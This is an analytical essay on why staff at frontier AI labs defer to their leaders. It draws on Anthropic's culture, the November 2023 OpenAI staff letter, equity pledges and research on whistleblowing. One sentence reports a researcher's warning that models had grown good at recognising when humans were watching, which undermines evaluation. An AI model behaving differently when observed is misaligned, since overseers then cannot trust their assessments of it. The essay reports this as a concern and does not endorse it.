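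Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's co-founders invited him in for a chat. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late, so any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder told him he was wrong, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Vendrov now thinks that was the moment he decided to join Anthropic.

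The co-founder may well have been right, since someone who talks to officials should know more about them than someone who doesn't, but Vendrov had no way to check. In a second essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that Anthropic's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. A company with that aim will always have important conversations that most of its employees can't hear.

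Mikhail Samin, an outside critic, tells Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics. Samin alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials much the same about existential risk as OpenAI's do, and suggests that staff ask for themselves. The accusation comes from an opponent, but the suggestion is sensible whether or not the accusation is true, because someone else who was in a confidential meeting can usually say what happened.

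Leaders' experience, like secret information, can be hard for staff to check. When Amodei defended the race to the top in October, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it has more force at the frontier, which he called "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". Amodei has run a frontier lab for years and may have learned this. But his employees weren't present for most of the lessons, so they have to take his conclusion on trust or look for their own evidence.

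### Who writes the doctrine

Leaders also shape the ideas that staff use to judge them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts a November 2026 Washington Post report that drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos. Amodei leads through essays, long Slack memos, and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, which staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, staff have absorbed several beliefs from these and treat them as obvious: that AI is bound to overtake people, that America has to hold back Chinese AI, and that Claude may be conscious.

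Amodei describes the talks as a way of managing Anthropic now that it has grown. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he could no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he concentrated on making the mission and values clear. He thought the company had done very well at "making everyone feel the mission" and at giving staff faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason.

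Many good executives work this way, but it means that a manager who has never spoken to Amodei may still use his framework to make decisions, and that arguments inside the company tend to be about whether a decision fits the framework. For example, the first premise of the replacement claim is that superhuman AI is inevitable, which reasonable people dispute. Where everyone treats it as obvious, a colleague who proposes trying to prevent superhuman AI seems to have misunderstood the situation.

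An employee who left this year summarized the culture more bluntly to the Post: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Only evidence that the company is irresponsible could count against that reasoning, and the company defines "responsible" in its own doctrine.

Some staff seem to credit Amodei with unusual foresight. 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by The Information, quotes one employee as saying that Amodei can see the future and another as saying that he has the singularity in his head. It also reports that Anthropic's economists showed him rough modelling in which AI added half a percentage point to American growth in a slow scenario and four points in a fast one. He replied that this was close to what he had in mind. If the economists already thought he could see the future, they might have taken his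 reply as confirmation of their model, although it was only another guess.

None of these reports can show how common deference is, because they rely on a few anonymous people in a company of more than 5,000, and some of the most striking phrases are office jokes. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, calls the staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's and says some researchers find the company "cultish". Devotion could mean that people have thought hard and agree, or that they have stopped thinking, and the word "cultish" doesn't show which.

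A written doctrine also makes it much easier to hold a leader to his reasoning, which critics of the Vision Quests tend to overlook. Amodei's essays are public and fairly specific, so an employee can quote them back at him, as Anthropic's critics have done all year.

### Hiring believers

The Post reports that Anthropic put recruits through a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager, presumably joking, texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

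Selection of this kind mostly produces agreement rather than deference, since someone who believed in the mission before joining has not deferred to anybody. But it leaves people who later start to doubt with fewer colleagues who could help them turn their unease into an argument. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which someone said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

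Vendrov's recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He agreed, though he was not sure whether the job offer depended on it. Later, when the company surprised staff with a sushi chef, a co-founder objected on Slack that they were not there to get rich and should serve rice and beans instead. Such gestures are good evidence that leaders are sincere. The risk is that staff who trust their leaders' motives will also trust their judgement, even though a founder who gives away a fortune can still be wrong about whether governments will act in time.

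Hiring has selected less strongly for belief in the mission as the company has grown. Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* that by August 2026 Amodei was worried that new hires were not there for the mission, though the headline is harsher than the concern. People who join for the salary may be less inclined to take Amodei's word about the future of humanity, but they may also see less reason to object when he gets it wrong.

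### Stakes high enough to make doubt dangerous

In a 2022 memo made public through court records, Amodei told staff he saw a 20 to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. He added that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

An employee who believes this has good reason to be careful about what they say and to whom. Vendrov recalls an FBI agent telling an all-hands meeting that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. One night, too worried to sleep, he ended up on phone calls with strangers, talking about his fear that labs were filling the world with AI systems that behaved like traumatised bureaucrats. He later considered reporting the second call to Anthropic's security team, but decided that he had shared only general ideas, of the kind people in AI safety discuss in public every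 week.

Secrecy about weights and training methods is sensible. But if staff also feel that their doubts are dangerous to share outside the company, they can discuss them only with colleagues, most of whom accept the same doctrine. High stakes alone don't justify deferring to leaders. If there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, an unchallenged mistake by the leaders is at least as frightening as a junior engineer's misplaced objection.

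### Losing every argument

Within weeks of joining, Vendrov had doubts. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would deploy its models for good, but found that others had already made most of those decisions and that the company was automating customer support to raise money for bigger models. He also couldn't see how training helpful, honest and harmless assistants would solve the problem of controlling much stronger systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he was too fond of his own grand theories, so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts".

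In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, and felt that the company was not doing what mattered. But he could not win any of the arguments, so he concluded he needed to work harder and find better evidence. When he told his manager he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested he work longer hours to fit in both those projects and the work the company needed.

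Nobody silenced Vendrov, but he treated losing an argument as proof that he was wrong, when it may only have shown that the other side was better prepared. Anthropic's leaders had spent years on these questions and had facts he lacked. A new employee with a vague objection would usually lose to them whether or not the objection was correct, so losing was weaker evidence than Vendrov thought.

It's hard to say which kind of objection Vendrov's was. Nearly four years later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That at least fits Vendrov's worry that the early research would not scale. But Vendrov had just come out of a long relationship and was still tired from running a start-up, so his unhappiness had other possible causes. His modesty about his own theories was also reasonable. He would have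 done better to write the objection down, note what would settle it, and look at it again in six months.

In a later interpretation that goes further than his memories, Vendrov argues that Anthropic works to accumulate power as long as it can still be seen as "the good guys", above all by its own staff. He grants that many individuals there are wholeheartedly pursuing the good and that the company makes serious sacrifices. In his view, thousands of people can only coordinate around a very short message, and "the good guys" is too short to say what good they are trying to do. If he is right, someone has to define that good for them, and the obvious person is the leader who gives the talks.

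### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others

OpenAI once made belief in its mission a job requirement. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that the lab based pay partly on how well staff had absorbed its Charter. A spreadsheet of what OpenAI expected at each technical level had a column for culture. Fairly junior employees had to understand and internalise the Charter, while very senior ones had to uphold it, improve it and hold others to it, in principle even their bosses.

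Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. Hao argues that the mission attracts talented people and money, and is vague enough for leaders to reinterpret as they need. This vagueness could plausibly lead to deference, because when nobody can say what it would mean for AGI to benefit all of humanity, staff have to rely on whoever has the authority to interpret the phrase. However, Hao is a severe critic of the company. The charge of vagueness also fits the mission statement much better than the stop-and-assist clause, which was concrete enough for outsiders to ask whether OpenAI still meant it.

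Anthropic's founders had refused to defer to leaders at OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's summary, Amodei's safety team held up negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months in 2019 because it feared that GPT-3, then unfinished, might become an AGI that nobody could control. Some colleagues privately mocked the team as a priesthood. The story is third-hand, and GPT-3 turned out not to be dangerous in that way. Still, holding up a badly needed investment is a much bolder way to weaken one's own company than most of what Anthropic's staff have since done in public.

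Google DeepMind staff have given little comparable testimony about deference, and there is some evidence of the opposite. TIME reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the division, had signed a letter urging Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, spent years publicly doubting that large language models would lead to human-level AI while the company invested heavily in them. Very little has come out of xAI, so it is unclear how much staff there defer.

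### Staff who disagree in public

*'Argue with Dario'* summarises remarks by Amol Avasarala, Anthropic's head of growth, that the company encourages employees to challenge leaders openly on Slack. One would expect an executive to say this, but Vendrov, who is no admirer, also remembered the leaders as very responsive to criticism. Amodei told Nathan Calvin that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not attract harsh criticism almost every day.

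Some staff have gone much further than Slack. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. One of them, Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer who was appalled by these statements, also quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

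Marks reports that people worry more as they become more senior and learn more. Tom should expect the opposite if he assumes that leaders know something reassuring about the technology. Leaders could still have secret knowledge about a rival that makes it right to continue despite the danger, but Tom would have to say which kind of secret he is relying on.

Hubinger's statement also shows that someone can be frank about risk and still support the company. We can't tell from a public post whether he examined Anthropic's strategy and agreed with it, as Ana did, or trusts its leaders to manage a danger that he has no plan for.

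By November the disagreement extended to strategy. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Employees at both companies feared that the unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning. Some researchers wanted all new training to stop, while others were sure that people would always be able to control AI. At OpenAI, Daniel Selsam had written in September that models had become so good at recognising when humans were watching that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate them.

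OpenAI's staff had objected to earlier decisions too. In March, according to The Information's *AI Agenda*, current and former employees complained on social media about an agreement with the Pentagon that seemed to accept some terms Anthropic had refused.

So at these two frontier labs, at least in late 2026, not everyone followed the leader. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether pressure from staff contributed. That so many of Axios's sources wanted to stay anonymous suggests that disagreeing over strategy still feels riskier than the official encouragement to argue implies.

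### What research on charities and whistleblowers adds

Researchers have studied moral purpose more closely in other kinds of organisation. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues, who interviewed people working in non-governmental organisations (NGOs), describe an "NGO halo effect", in which staff glorify their organisation's goodness and become more prone to unethical behaviour, or less able to see it. They identify three ways this happens. A noble mission can seem to justify bad means. Staff can think their own morals are superior to the rules that bind others. They can also be naive about colleagues, assuming that anyone who chose such work must be good.

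The last of these resembles Amodei's hope that everyone at Anthropic has faith in everyone else's reasons for being there. Such faith makes a company pleasant to work in and greatly reduces suspicion, but it also makes people less likely to check those reasons.

Interviews can show how people in idealistic organisations explain misconduct, but they can't show that idealism makes it more common. For that, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without a strong moral purpose. NGO scandals also differ from the strategic choices labs face. They typically involve fraud or the abuse of vulnerable people, which almost everyone condemns once it comes to light, whereas honest people disagree about whether a lab should accept a bit more risk to stay ahead. The halo effect is therefore more useful for understanding how a lab might miss misconduct by its own staff than for judging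 whether its strategy is wrong.

In five studies of whistleblowing published in 2013, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young examined the idea that people who witness wrongdoing have to trade fairness against loyalty. In one study, 74 people described a time they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 others described a time they had kept quiet. Those who reported used about ten times as many words about fairness and justice as those who kept quiet, who used about twice as many words about loyalty.

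People may remember their motives as better than they were, so the experiments matter more. The researchers asked some participants to write an essay in favour of fairness and others to write one in favour of loyalty. Those who had spent a few minutes writing about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing, and in an online marketplace they were more likely to actually report another worker. In 2019 the same researchers analysed a survey of more than 40,000 US federal employees and found that both moral concerns and practical ones, such as fear of reprisal, helped predict who had reported wrongdoing.

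If a short essay can shift behaviour, years of talks about a shared mission might shift it too. But people risk nothing by reporting a stranger's sloppy work online, whereas a lab employee risks friends, a career and a lot of money. Federal employees have legal protections and inspectors general to report to, but most lab staff have neither for concerns about strategy. A mission narrative also changes what people are loyal to, as when Anthropic tells its staff that they are loyal to humanity. One person who takes that seriously might report a problem out of loyalty, while another might keep quiet because they think humanity needs the company. We can't predict from these studies which response will be more common.

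### When it is reasonable to defer

A frontier lab could not function if everyone insisted on checking everything. The engineer who maintains a computing cluster can't also check the biological safeguards, the export rules and the state of Chinese research. Some of what leaders know is confidential for good reasons.

A company in which everyone acted on private judgement would also be unsafe, even if its staff were unusually wise. Suppose 100 employees could each wreck a training run or leak a model, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that they should. The chance that at least one of them does it is about 87%. When any one member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most mistaken, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

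This is a strong argument against drastic, irreversible actions. It gives far less reason to keep quiet, since an engineer who argues for a delay, or refuses to work on something, leaves the decision with the group. It gives no reason to adopt the leaders' opinion as one's own. Suppose that nine engineers each judge a question correctly 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. If eight defer to the ninth, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though all nine appear to agree. In practice colleagues share many of the same biases, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a lab benefits most when staff form their own opinions, say what they are, and then usually go along with the result, which makes Leila more useful to it than Tom.

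Tom's kind of deference becomes unreasonable when no evidence could change it. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the lab's strategy is unsound. Suppose also that 20% of decisions would baffle him under a sound strategy, because of things he can't see, and 40% would under an unsound one. Each baffling decision should then double the odds that the strategy is unsound, so three of them should raise his estimate to about 47%. He should also count the decisions that made sense, and five of those would bring the estimate back down to about 17%. But if he explains each baffling decision by supposing another secret, he will stay at 10% whatever his leaders do.

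Leaving the judgement to leaders is also unreasonable when nobody can check them. Tom doesn't have to see the secret himself. He can ask whether anyone outside the leadership, such as an independent director or an embedded evaluator, has seen it and could have said no. If such a person looked at the evidence and agreed, Tom has a fairly good reason to go along, but he has only the leaders' word if everyone who has seen it wanted to start training.

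## Belief, money, contracts or friendship: the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 is as hard to interpret as a low resignation rate.

On Friday 17 November, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the chairman, from the board. The only public reason they gave was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Talks about his return failed over the weekend, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire both men. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join them at Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

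Staff may have signed the letter for several reasons. It seems to show the mission narrative at its strongest, because they invoked the mission while defeating the board, whose job was to hold the company to it. But they also had a lot of money at stake and a job offer from Microsoft, the board had told them almost nothing, and many of them liked Sam Altman.

### What the signatories meant by "the mission"

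Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the full letter, which begins with the company's achievements: the best models, safety work that "shapes global norms", and products with millions of users. The signatories then accuse the board of having "undermined our mission and company". They use the word "mission" four times without explaining it, and they never mention humanity, which OpenAI's official mission is meant to benefit. "The public" comes last in their list of what the board's resignation would serve, after the mission, the company, stakeholders and employees.

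The signatories also complain that the board told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, described that exchange under oath in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He recalls the executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, an academic on the board, answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that.

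Toner and the executives meant different things by "mission". Toner saw it as a duty to humanity and the company as a means of carrying it out. If nobody could trust the company, it might fail in that duty, and the world might then be better off without it. The executives treated the mission as something only OpenAI could carry out, so losing the company meant losing the mission. This is close to the boldest version of the special-trust claim. The replacement claim could lead to the same conclusion if less careful companies would pick up OpenAI's staff and technology.

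OpenAI's own documents fit Toner's reading better. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause makes sense only if the mission can survive the company stepping aside. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that nonprofits have no owners and exist to pursue a mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. (Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour.)

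Even a board that understands its mission correctly can misjudge what would serve it. If OpenAI had collapsed, many of its researchers would have continued working at Microsoft or elsewhere, without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever was more careful than either side. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but said that at that moment it "definitely" would not be.

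Toner did not want to destroy the company. She told the Wall Street Journal that the board had meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and wrote after stepping down that the directors had not been trying to slow its work (Fortune, 2023). The signatories were therefore not rejecting a safety measure. Many of them thought the board was willing to lose the company over a dispute it would not explain.

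The staff's threat is hard to reconcile with their complaint. They condemned the board for being willing to see OpenAI destroyed, then threatened to destroy it themselves by moving to Microsoft, which has no duty to put humanity first. The two positions are consistent if staff thought the mission belonged to the team and would move with it. Altman seems to have thought something similar, as he answered Microsoft's announcement with "The mission continues" (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). Staff also posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But they may simply have been bargaining, with no intention of leaving.

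Sutskever also testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Anthropic was excited, he said, but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Someone who mainly wanted advanced AI in careful hands might have welcomed the merger, or might have objected that it would concentrate power. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", and when a lawyer asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." People can be attached to a company they helped build without having any theory of what it does for the world.

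### Why the signatures alone reveal so little

Because 97% of the staff signed, a signature is almost no evidence of the signatory's motives. Suppose half the staff, 385 people, were firm believers in the mission. Believers would then make up 48.5% of the signatories if all 23 people who did not sign were believers, and 51.5% if none were. Evidence about motives has to come from who signed early, what they knew, and what they did or said later.

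| If this was the main reason for signing | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Belief in the mission | Staff to ask who would control the technology if OpenAI collapsed |
| The pending share sale | People with the most equity to sign first |
| Microsoft's job offers | Staff to be happy to move there |
| The board's silence | People who had seen its evidence to hold back |
| Pressure from colleagues | A rush of late signatures, and doubts in private |
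| Affection for Altman | Staff to reject any other chief executive |

More than one of these reasons probably applied to most people.

### The share sale

Many of OpenAI's staff were about to become rich, at least on paper. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December. Shontell reported that nobody had yet wired the money and that the deal had almost no chance of going ahead without Altman. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

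Altman, by contrast, treated employees' willingness to lose their equity as a sign of commitment to the mission. At Davos two months later, he said that a mass resignation would have "torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*).

This would be strong evidence if the signatories had resigned. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", though they added that they would do so imminently unless the board gave way, and their equity was already in danger. For example, an employee's shares might have been worth $2 million if Altman returned and $200,000 if he did not. If the letter raised the chance of his return from 30% to 80%, the expected value of those shares rose from $740,000 to $1.64 million. The staff as a group could therefore protect their equity by threatening to resign,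 and would have had to give it up only if the threat failed and they carried it out.

DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* summarises a Business Insider report in which one employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Two anonymous people can't speak for more than 700 staff, but they had little reason to make themselves look this mercenary.

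Sutskever's behaviour is harder to explain by money. He voted to dismiss Altman about two weeks before the share sale was due to close, which someone protecting their equity would be unlikely to do. He testified that on the Saturday after the vote he was not concerned about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it had been worth. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. That choice suggests he believed in the project, even though joining OpenAI eventually paid far better than Google would have.

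### Microsoft as a refuge and as a danger

Microsoft made the threat believable. The signatories cited its assurance that it had jobs for all of them, and Pringle reports that it offered to match their pay. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, made a similar offer to any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023). Researchers with rare skills therefore risked little by signing.

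That explains how staff could risk threatening the board, but not why they wanted Altman back. Most did not want to work for Microsoft, according to Wccftech, which also drew on Business Insider's reporting. Best of AI's summary of the same report adds that they thought the company slow and bureaucratic, and that few expected it to honour its verbal promise to match their equity. GeekWire judged that Microsoft's announcement was more a way to keep its relationship with Altman and reassure Wall Street than a definite plan. If staff had found the offer attractive, they would have had less reason to demand anything from the board.

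Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed the letter only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), a Business Insider article, reports her testimony.

Campbell was relying on the replacement claim, with Microsoft as the less careful rival. That claim did not require her to admire Altman or to think that only OpenAI could be trusted. Signing was still a gamble, because each signature made a move to Microsoft more likely if the board refused to give way. She was testifying for Musk and had left OpenAI when it closed her team, so she had some reason to play down any enthusiasm she once felt for Altman. But she also testified that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than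 OpenAI, which did not help Musk's side.

On the Monday, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public statement of support. She told him it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Murati may have feared what those labs would do with the researchers, but an executive at any technology company might have sent the same message.

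### What the board did not tell the staff

Staff had an ordinary reason to be angry, because directors whom many of them barely knew had removed their chief executive and would not say what he had done. The signatories complained that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly asked the board for specific facts and received no written evidence.

At the other directors' request, Sutskever had compiled written evidence in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He also thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to stop them. Secrecy may have been the only way the board could act, but it left staff unable to judge whether the dismissal was justified.

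Altman's side said more. Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Employees that weekend had a dramatic account from people they knew and almost no explanation from directors they did not know.

OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary, quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, the board acted within its discretion after losing trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the board acted without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and did not expect to destabilise the company. Staff could lose confidence in the board over this conduct without having any view about the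 future of humanity.

The board's silence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because two people who already knew its reasons also signed the letter. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati, whose name came first on the letter, had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots.

Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). At the trial he defended his reasons for wanting Altman out, but criticised the rest of the board for rushing. WIRED quotes him as saying that he had put his life into OpenAI and "simply cared for it". He seems to have accepted a leader he distrusted because the alternative was to lose the company. He may have wanted to save it for the sake of the mission, out of love for what he had built, or both.

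Murati's motives are less clear. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had lost the fight partly because Murati changed sides, so Toner's description is hardly neutral. Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but said they were entirely about management.

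### Colleagues, bosses and friends

Neowin counted nearly 500 signatures on the Monday, and Shontell counted more than 500 by late morning in New York. By the end of the day there were 747. Many of those who signed later may have done so only because they were in California and had just woken up. But each new name also made it harder to refuse, and if Altman returned, he could easily work out which few people had not signed.

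Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressured to sign. In a 2024 podcast interview, covered by Gizmodo, Toner said staff were told they had to choose between bringing Altman back and seeing OpenAI destroyed. She also said people were "really afraid" to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner has an interest in believing that staff acted from fear, and her account doesn't show how many did.

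Leaders were also involved in the campaign. Field reports that Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. If people expect the chief executive to return, and he is discussing the timing of a petition for his own reinstatement, a junior employee may reasonably wonder what will happen if they don't sign it.

Employees also felt affection for Altman, and hundreds of them posted hearts online to support his return. Affection for colleagues may have mattered as much. When Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, he wrote that he loved what they had built together and wanted to "reunite the company". He had officiated at Brockman's wedding, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife had cried and pleaded with Sutskever at the office to change his mind.

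An older case shows that loyalty to a leader can move staff to protest without a mission narrative about keeping technology out of dangerous hands. In 2014 the board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, whom staff admired for treating them generously. Workers walked out, customers shopped elsewhere, and after about six weeks of protest his relatives agreed to sell him their shares. Nobody had offered all the workers jobs elsewhere, so they took a greater risk than most of OpenAI's signatories.

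### Contracts that kept people quiet

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned. OpenAI gave some employees only seven days to sign.

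Altman apologised. He said he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

These contracts can't explain why people signed the letter, since they took effect when somebody left, and many employees do not seem to have known about them. But they may explain who kept quiet. A former employee who agreed with the board that weekend risked a fortune by publicly criticising Altman's leadership. So did anyone who signed reluctantly, left that winter, and wanted to explain why. The public record from those months therefore probably makes staff look more united than they were. Later testimony is more informative, though much of it comes from people who had fallen out with the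 company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he wanted to remain free to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in equity, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later changed its policy and he kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

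Altman praised the letter's signatories for being willing to give up most of their wealth for the mission. Kokotajlo actually made that choice, since he expected to lose most of his wealth by not signing, whereas the signatories could protect theirs by signing. His refusal is among the clearest public evidence of belief outweighing pay at a frontier lab. But his belief about the danger of AGI and what he owed the public led him to act against OpenAI's interests.

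### Larger fortunes, and pledges to give them away

The sums at stake have since grown. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the 2023 figure. By May 2026 WIRED valued the company at $850 billion, and Brockman had told the court that he held about $30 billion of shares. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning a share sale for its staff at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

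Anthropic then went public in November, and Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. At that price, for each 1% of the company that its roughly 5,000 employees own together, the average holding is $3.5 million per person. Founders and early staff presumably hold far more than recent recruits.

Shares that staff cannot yet sell give them a reason to protect the company's value and avoid trouble, while having cash makes it easier to resign. Much of the open disagreement of 2026 came after staff at both companies had been able to sell shares. But the companies' models also became much more alarming in the same period, so the timing is weak evidence that cash made people braver.

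Google DeepMind could be a useful comparison. Its staff typically receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. They can sell these shares on the open market once they vest, and the share price still depends heavily on advertising. They therefore have less financial reason than Anthropic's staff to protect their own lab's lead. If they were equally protective of it, pay would be a poor explanation of the behaviour at Anthropic.

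Many people at Anthropic have promised to give much of their equity away. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Vendrov agreed to a similar pledge before joining in 2022. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to match donated equity three to one, on up to half of an employee's grant. Later advertisements offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

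Pledging shares to charity weakens an employee's selfish reason to care about the share price, but adds an altruistic one. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Charities will then receive $20 million, and the employee will keep $5 million. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, the charities' loss would mean 400 fewer lives saved.

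If a colleague proposed a delay that might cause such a fall, an employee who had pledged nothing would stand to lose $1 million and might feel slightly ashamed of objecting for that reason. An employee who had pledged could object on behalf of 400 strangers instead. A more generous pledge therefore makes it easier to protect the share price with a clear conscience. This is a financial version of the process Zarkesh described.

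The objection should still fail on the donor's own terms if the delay does much for safety. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the donations of all Anthropic's staff and the company's matching shares are worth $50 billion. A 10% fall would cost charities $5 billion, enough to save a million lives at $5,000 each. A million people are one in 8,000 of the world's population, or 0.0125%. A delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points would therefore save more lives in expectation than the lost donations would have. Someone who puts the risk anywhere near Amodei's 20 to 30% should give the share price very little weight.

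People can look up the value of their shares, but can only guess how much a delay would reduce the risk. Those who plan to donate to AI safety research may also feel that a lower share price directly harms safety. If they sold their shares early and put the proceeds into a charitable fund with other investments, the good they hope to do would no longer depend on their employer's success.

### How much belief can explain

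OpenAI's staff might well have rebelled without any mission narrative. They had a share sale to rescue, a board that would not explain itself, colleagues who were signing the letter, and a popular chief executive with somewhere else to go. Those reasons could plausibly have persuaded a large majority to sign.

Belief is more useful for explaining why so few people held out. Employees like Campbell, who worried about advanced AI and had doubts about the company's direction, were the most likely to side with a board that put the nonprofit's mission first. The replacement claim gave them a reason to sign anyway. It may have turned a large majority into a nearly unanimous one, though the testimony of a few signatories can't establish that.

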